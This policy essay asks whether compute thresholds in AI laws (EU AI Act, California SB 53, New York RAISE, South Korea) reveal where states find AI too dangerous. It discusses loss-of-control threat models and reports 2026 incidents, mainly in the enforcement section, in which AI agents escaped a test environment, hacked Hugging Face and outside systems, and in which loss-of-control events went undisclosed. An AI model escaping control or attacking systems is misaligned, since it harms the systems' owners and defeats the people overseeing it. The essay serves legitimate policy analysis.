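# Compute and capability thresholds in AI law as national danger lines

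## What would it mean for a law to mark the point at which a state finds AI too dangerous?

Several laws on artificial intelligence place extra duties on a developer once the computation used to train a model passes a fixed amount. The European Union's AI Act sets the amount at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets it at 10^26. Legislators wrote these numbers for domestic use, to decide which developers carry the heavier duties. But foreign governments can read them too, and a number that singles out some AI models for special care may seem like a clue to what a government fears. Could a rival state learn from it where that government thinks AI becomes too dangerous?

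A danger line is the point at which a state judges AI development too dangerous to continue, or to tolerate in a rival. A government may keep this judgement secret, hold it only vaguely or not have reached it yet. A red line is a limit that a state publicly announces to a rival, with a threat to respond if the rival crosses it. A government may fear something without announcing a red line, or announce one over something it does not much fear. A statute might therefore be good evidence of a danger line without being a red line.

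### What the numbers count

Both numbers are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations that a developer uses to train a model. Depending on the law, the total may also include later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Engineers usually estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^25.

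Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs. The usual estimate is two operations per parameter for each token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes around 2 × 10^14 operations, about one fifty-billionth of the number used in training. The figures in the two laws refer to training compute.

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand chips would need about 116 days to perform 10^26. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

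A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at an amount of training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned before SB 53 became law, describes any threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. A capability threshold is instead set at what a model can do, as shown by tests or expert judgement, for instance whether it can find exploitable flaws in software. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists. This matters for a danger line because a government that wants to prevent a dangerous capability would rather identify the risk before a model has it.

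### Deterrence, and the fear of losing control

Deterrence means keeping another party from doing something by making it expect more harm than gain from the act. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines it as influencing what another party does by shaping how that party sees its risks. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observes that the United States might win an all-out war with China but will not risk the destruction of a major American city to do so. Deterrence can work even if the deterred side is hostile or dishonest, but that side needs some idea of which act will bring the response.

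Fear of a rival's retaliation is one reason for restraint, but with advanced AI, a developer may also have reason to fear its own product. One such fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations' systems. Both companies paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington. People could still intervene, but only after the models had reached real targets.

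Katzke and Futerman base their case for mutual restraint on this fear. They write about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race for it assume that it would overwhelm the strongest militaries on earth. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the state that built it as much as anyone else. They take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if the assumption is true, because a decisive lead implies very fast progress, which leaves little time to work out methods of control.

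A state that fears AI may still build it. Katzke and Futerman give a hypothetical case in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards both outcomes as the worst possible, it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent.

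They model the general situation as a trust dilemma, a game in which each player prefers joint restraint but wants to race if the other races. In their illustrative scores, two states that hold back get 10 each and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to it and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore the better choice once p is above one in nine, which requires very little trust. But the result depends heavily on how frightening winning alone looks to the winner. If the lone racer's score rises from 2 to 9, the required confidence rises to one in two. If it rises above 10, no degree of confidence is enough, because the game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

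Some observers think Washington and Beijing are already in this situation. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments understand that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other getting it first even more. The argument is that everyone bears the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is largely about how each government ranks these two fears. Outsiders can't look up that ranking, which depends on what each government believes about its chances of controlling what it builds.

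Public statements are a poor guide to those beliefs. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain always under human control. On 8 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause", the Center for American Progress reports. His reason is consistent with either game, because it could come from a government that would stop if China did or from one that would race regardless and finds China a convenient explanation. When Xi and Trump met at the White House later that month, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

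### Why each side needs to know where the other's danger begins

In the trust dilemma, a state can either develop superintelligence or refrain, but actual AI development is gradual and has no obvious dividing line. Suppose one government thinks the danger begins when AI systems can run AI research on their own, and another thinks it begins much later. The second will continue in good faith past the first's limit, and the first will conclude that its rival is racing. They end up in the bad outcome even though both are afraid and would rather stop. Conditional restraint therefore seems to require that each side know, at least roughly, where the other thinks the danger starts.

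This is an inference from the model, and Katzke and Futerman might resist it. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make the boundary fairly obvious. That seems optimistic, because most of the leading AI companies plan to have AI systems take over AI research, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, and these companies also sell AI products to the public.

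"Too dangerous" can also cover two different fears. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project on the geopolitics of advanced AI, distinguishes them. A state that believes its rival is close to superintelligence may fear being subjugated, or it may fear what the system will do to humanity once it escapes human control. These fears may arise at different points, and a safety law would at best provide evidence about the second.

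In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China had not agreed on a point at which AI becomes too dangerous. Ahead of talks planned for September, the Center for American Progress urged both governments to define the "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow down. It took the phrase from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which had asked for a distinction between such threats and technological competition. In late September, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in any major military action involving AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That rule concerns the use of AI in war, and Bessent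 described no limit on how capable a model may become or how much computation may go into it.

Misreading such a law is more dangerous if states also threaten to act on their fears. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states make such threats, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that sought sole dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the threat is retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name fully autonomous AI research as one activity that would warrant sabotage, but they and their critics disagree about how exact such red lines must be.

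### The case for reading a statute, and the case against

A statutory threshold has several features that would help it mark the point at which a state finds AI too dangerous. It is public, whereas the US government's current arrangements for vetting new models rest on an unpublished framework. It is a number, so translation and diplomatic phrasing do little to blur it. It is also harder to abandon than a public promise, which Katzke and Futerman class as a relatively weak way for a state to commit itself because breaking it mainly damages credibility. To change a number in a law, officials must normally go through a legislature or a formal rule-making procedure, in public and with opponents watching.

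The law also binds domestic companies, which may matter most to a suspicious rival, because a government that burdens its own industry gives better evidence of real concern than one that only lectures others. The CCTV post demanded that the United States prove its rules work on its own companies before asking China to accept any.

On a simpler reading, however, the number is only an administrative filter of the kind regulators commonly use. Bommasani and colleagues mention that American labour law spares businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties, and that US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened supervision. The bank threshold marks the size at which closer supervision seemed worthwhile, not the size at which Washington would find a bank intolerable. The California report argues that useful AI thresholds are likewise pragmatic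 compromises between what lawmakers care about and what can be measured; training compute, if used at all, may serve best as an easy first screen. On this view, a rival who studied the 10^25 or 10^26 threshold would learn only where a past negotiation ended.

The idea that a regulatory threshold could also serve as a signal between states comes from combining two separate debates. Hendrycks and Khoja write about what might provoke sabotage and do not draw their red lines from domestic statutes. Bommasani and colleagues treat thresholds as a way to decide which developers carry which duties. The idea therefore needs its own justification, and three tests help assess whether it has one.

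A rival state must be able to tell where the line is and when somebody crosses it. A published number shows where the line is, but the rival may still be unable to detect a crossing inside a data centre that no foreigner can inspect.

The line must also be stable, meaning that it stays the same or changes in a way that others can predict. A threshold that rose each year by a published formula would qualify, because a rival could plan around it, but one that officials could change at any moment would not, no matter how long they had left it unchanged.

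The line must also be valid, meaning that it tracks danger. Models above it should be more dangerous than models below it, by enough that an observer learns something when a model crosses it. Legibility and stability cannot make up for a lack of validity. A law that based its trigger on the number of letters in a model's name could be clear and stable, but it would not track danger. A secret test run by a government's best experts might track danger closely, but a rival could learn nothing from it.

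Even if a line passed all three tests, the law might not commit the state to do anything. A statute can require a company to file a report and leave the government free to ignore it. Deterrence and conditional restraint both depend on what a government will do when the line is reached, whether that means halting its own developers or acting against a foreign one. It is also somewhat unclear whose line it would be, because California conducts no foreign policy and the EU's member states keep their own armed forces.

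## What do the enacted thresholds say, and what happens when a model crosses one?

A developer whose model crosses one of these thresholds must notify officials, assess risks or publish documents, depending on the law. None of the laws requires the developer to stop training or keep the model off the market solely because it crossed the threshold. Some governments can restrict a model, but only under separate conditions.

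In a hypothetical case, a company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans to train a general-purpose language model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offer it in Europe, the United States and South Korea. That amount of compute is five times the EU's threshold and half of California's.

### A rebuttable presumption in the European Union

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* recounts that most regulators first responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

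The Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, this class includes any model with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model that it judges equivalent, whatever its training compute. The Act therefore uses compute as evidence that a model is near the front of the field, which is a relative position rather than a fixed level of danger.

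Under the Act's preamble, a model's total includes the computation used for every activity meant to improve it before release, including pre-training (the long first phase of learning from raw data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Commission added guidelines on 18 July 2025. Under these guidelines, a developer should estimate the total before the main training run begins, and the estimate can be off by up to 30 per cent. For the imaginary model, any estimate between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10^25 would be acceptable, and that whole range is above the threshold.

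Many companies adapt somebody else's model instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original's training compute becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's duties. For the imaginary model, a third is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A medical software firm that fine-tunes the model with 10^22 FLOP stays far below that, but a rival laboratory that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it further becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and do not bind the EU's courts.

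Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so the notice should normally arrive before the model is finished.

The company can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It might show that the training went badly and that the model performs well below the leading models. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with that classification.

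Article 55 then adds four duties to the documentation and copyright rules that apply to general-purpose models more widely. The company must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and it must protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The duty to mitigate goes furthest because it requires the company to act on a risk as well as document it, but the Act does not specify how much risk may remain.

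A developer can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice independent experts drew up in 2025. Article 55 requires developers who follow neither an approved code nor a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". It also applies confidentiality rules to the information the Commission obtains, so a foreign government might learn from the public list that a model is in the class, but not what the tests found.

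For the first year, the Commission could not fine a developer that ignored these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $2 billion in turnover could be fined up to $60 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its answer.

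### Disclosure in California

In California, SB 53 imposes no duties for the imaginary model. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for many uses) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.

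A model can cross California's line long after its first release. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and later spent another 6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply. The same model may have a different total under EU law, which counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, because California's definition does not mention synthetic data.

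A company that crosses the line becomes a frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer largely decides what its disclosures contain. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill set no particular standards for them and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks.

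The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The imaginary company would be one. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires such a company to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions it takes and how it secures unreleased models. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and, normally every three months, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

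California's threshold of 10^26 operations determines which companies must write down where they think danger begins. Each company, not the state, chooses that point, so two companies can choose different ones.

The statute does define the harm it is concerned with. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things:

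- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk comes closer to stating what a government fears than the 10^26 threshold does, because it names loss of control and specifies an amount of harm. However, the law links the definition to the threshold only by requiring developers above the threshold to consider the risk. In its findings, the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

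Only large frontier developers face SB 53's penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as large. A start-up that trains a model above 10^26 also has duties under the Act, but the Act sets no fine for ignoring them. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* notes that a large developer is liable for failures such as not publishing a required document or not following its own framework.

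California had reasons for passing such a light law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts early may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. On this account, 10^26 is the point at which California wants to know more, and a rival would be badly mistaken to think California wants development to end there.

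### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Much of the final text comes from California. The amended act keeps the 10^26 threshold, drops the cost test and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, uses revenue to identify the large developers.

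New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, against California's 15 days, and a repeat offender can owe $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking and enforcement authority, which could make the duties stricter without a new statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the law as applying to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

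Illinois has enacted a related law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired it. The imaginary model is below New York's threshold, and since Illinois took California's approach, the Illinois law probably wouldn't cover it either.

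South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by decree, and which also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. The operator of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The imaginary model again falls below the compute threshold. Even for a larger one, the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

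| Law | Threshold | What counts | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Pre-training, synthetic data, fine-tuning | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; mitigate risks; report incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
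| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published framework and risk summaries | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California | Similar to California's, with disclosure filings and a 72-hour incident deadline | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
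| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further conditions | Cumulative training compute | Operators of qualifying AI systems | Assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents; report to the ministry | 30 million won, for defying a corrective order | 22 January 2026; fines deferred for at least a year |

The imaginary model therefore has systemic risk under EU law, but it is too small to trigger a filing requirement in California, New York or South Korea. A simple explanation for the difference is that the EU wanted to cover more companies. A rival that treated these thresholds as danger lines would have to conclude instead that the EU fears a model that the other three governments do not.

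### Powers that could make a developer stop

Article 93 of the AI Act is the strongest evidence that these laws impose more than paperwork. It allows the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers to take precautions, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter.

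Article 93 gives the Commission the power to withdraw a model from the market, but crossing 10^25 does not trigger it. The imaginary model could stay on sale in Europe for years with its notification filed and its evaluations done. The power also extends to models below the threshold. The Commission has to judge the particular model, and an outside observer cannot infer that judgement from the compute figure.

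The Commission's power is also limited to the EU market. If it had the imaginary model withdrawn, the company could go on selling it in Asia and training its successor in Texas. The Act regulates models that providers place on the EU market, so a laboratory that never offered its model in Europe would generally have no duties under it. A state that fears another country's superintelligence project is worried about the work inside the laboratory, which a sales ban would not stop.

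If South Korea's ministry finds that an operator has broken the Act, it can also order the operator to stop or correct the violation. For the safety duties, this would ordinarily mean doing the missing risk assessment. If an operator has done its assessments and filed its results, the ministry has no violation to correct, however powerful the system is.

Companies also set a different kind of stopping rule for themselves. Those that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria set in advance. SB 53 has a similar effect, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If the imaginary company, once over 10^26 operations, had written in its framework that it would halt training when a model could do AI research unaided, the state could fine it for continuing.

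This is the closest any of these laws comes to an enforceable stop, and the company decides where to set it. The company can also move it, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A foreign government that wanted to know where American AI development would pause might learn more from these frameworks than from the statute, but the frameworks describe what companies under commercial pressure intend to do.

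Legislators have considered going further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a cost test. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to keep the ability to shut a model down. In its July 2025 analysis, the Assembly committee contrasted this with a provision of SB 53, which it described as "a disclosure requirement only" with no such shutdown duty. New York's bill of June 2025 would also have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban.

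Both states kept the 10^26 threshold but changed the consequence of crossing it from a possible ban on release to a requirement to produce documents.

### Enforcement so far

California's SB 53 faced an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, KQED reported. The agents had escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is very much the conduct that SB 53 describes in its definition of catastrophic risk.

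Yet at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was referring to the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, not to a compute threshold. That definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

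The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the July agents fit this description, since OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had not set out to elicit deception. LawAI, a legal research institute, says in a commentary that it is "far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory disclosure under the California, New York or Illinois law.

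The episode changed some positions. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier, broader bill (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

Accusations that a company broke SB 53 have come from outside the government. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments, which the new law had made binding. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the model as the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. In September, the group made a similar complaint about newer models, alleging that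 OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can seek the Act's penalties.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but built the case on laws other than SB 53. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code section that lets public bodies end a public nuisance. The case does not need SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still support it, because breaching another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

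Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 punishes similar failures, but the complaint uses this one to argue that the company's public assurances were misleading. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

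OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The complaint disputes this, describing OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" and similar material (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

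What the state can win depends heavily on which law it sues under. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, though courts can count violations in other ways. More important, Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and surrender any profits from them. SB 53 provides for fines against developers but no comparable power to stop what they are doing.

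A private lawsuit goes further. On 12 November, four days before Bonta filed, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and cites thousands of reported cyberattacks and similar loss-of-control events. The groups may well fail, since courts rarely freeze a whole industry's work. But they are seeking the halt that a danger line would require, under a general business statute that applies regardless of training compute.

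## How were the numbers chosen, and have they been kept up to date?

The United States adopted the first of these thresholds, 10^26 operations, in an executive order in October 2023. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 less than six weeks later, and California then used the American figure in its bills. The United States has since revoked its order, while the European and Californian numbers have never changed. Over the same period, the number of models above the European threshold has grown from about four to several dozen.

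### A federal threshold that lasted fifteen months

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, so the drafters evidently thought that some kinds of model become worrying with far less computation. Both numbers applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly.

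The order does not explain how 10^26 was chosen. The number may come from a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from a research group in Grenoble, quotes that paper's suggestion of "one simple approach", which was to presume that any foundation model above some amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Nobody had tested a model of that size, because none was known to exist.

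Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how much computation goes into AI models. In 2024 its *Large-Scale AI Models* database contained no model that the institute believed to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, used about a fifth of that amount. It expected the largest models to pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 or 2025 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. The order was therefore aimed at the next generation of models.

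The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but never completed it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, came out the following month, though its training must have been well advanced while the order was still in force.

The 10^26 threshold was set by an executive order, which is a much weaker commitment than a statute because a president can cancel it with a signature. A foreign government that had taken the threshold for America's danger line would have seen it disappear because of an election, with no change in the technology.

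### The bargain in Brussels

EU lawmakers first argued about whether to regulate general-purpose models at all. The Commission's 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and the member states largely kept that approach in their position of December 2022, adopted days after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and sought to make developers of foundation models identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, with help from independent experts.

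In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. Developers would publish technical data sheets about their models and face sanctions only after repeated breaches, Agence Europe reported. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the three governments worried that heavy restrictions would keep European companies such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha from competing.

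Compute came up late in the AI Act negotiations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a hundred-thousand-fold range, before they settled on 10^25. Negotiators who considered such different numbers probably did not agree on where danger begins.

Outside the room, opinions differed just as much:

- The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) recommended stricter binding rules from 10^24 FLOP. The organisation, a non-profit that works on AI governance, estimated that even Parliament's demanding version would cost developers between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of their total investment in a model.
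- Philipp Hacker (2023), a law professor, approved of the duties but thought 10^25 too high, since to his knowledge it caught only GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models.
- The German AI Association, in *EU AI Act* (2023), objected to using compute at all, given the trend towards smaller models. It complained that negotiators had tightened the criterion in the last round.

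Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, and on binding rules it had. But the governments also gained something, because in December 2023 a threshold of 10^25 imposed the extra duties on a few American companies and, as far as anyone knew, on no European one. No document shows that negotiators chose the number for that reason, though it would explain why both sides could accept it.

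If the threshold of 10^25 FLOP was meant to spare Mistral, it did not do so for long. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that its successor that July took about twice as much. The first estimate is based on the reported cost of training. It is only 10% above the threshold and could easily be wrong by more than that.

### What California gave up

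California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill took its threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order and added a cost test of $100 million, which protected universities and start-ups. Under the bill, a developer that fine-tuned another developer's covered model had its own duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

Besides the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the shutdown requirement, the bill called for yearly independent audits. For a first violation that caused serious harm, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For any model that met the cost test, that maximum was at least $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

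From 2027, SB 1047 would also have let a state agency update the compute threshold by regulation, without a new vote in the legislature.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Among other objections, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which became the California report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues.

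The report advised against relying on generic measures of company size to set a law's scope, because a small company can build a leading model and a large one may do little with AI. It described training compute as the most attractive cost-based measure but favored combining it with other measures for most purposes. It also urged lawmakers to provide for changes to both a threshold's value and what it measures.

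SB 53 follows some of this advice, since a company with only a small model has no duties under it, however large the company is. But its revenue test for the heavier duties is the kind of company-level measure the report cautioned against.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. He had an opportunity to propose a different danger threshold, but the new law still applied only to the largest models, at the same 10^26 operations. Lawmakers kept the threshold from Biden's order even though Trump had revoked that order eight months earlier.

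California's lawmakers did weaken the means of changing the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must assess, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still reflect the technology, and send its recommendations to the legislature. The department cannot change the threshold itself. A recommendation to move it to 10^27 would have to become a bill and pass both houses, and companies on either side of the proposed threshold could lobby over it.

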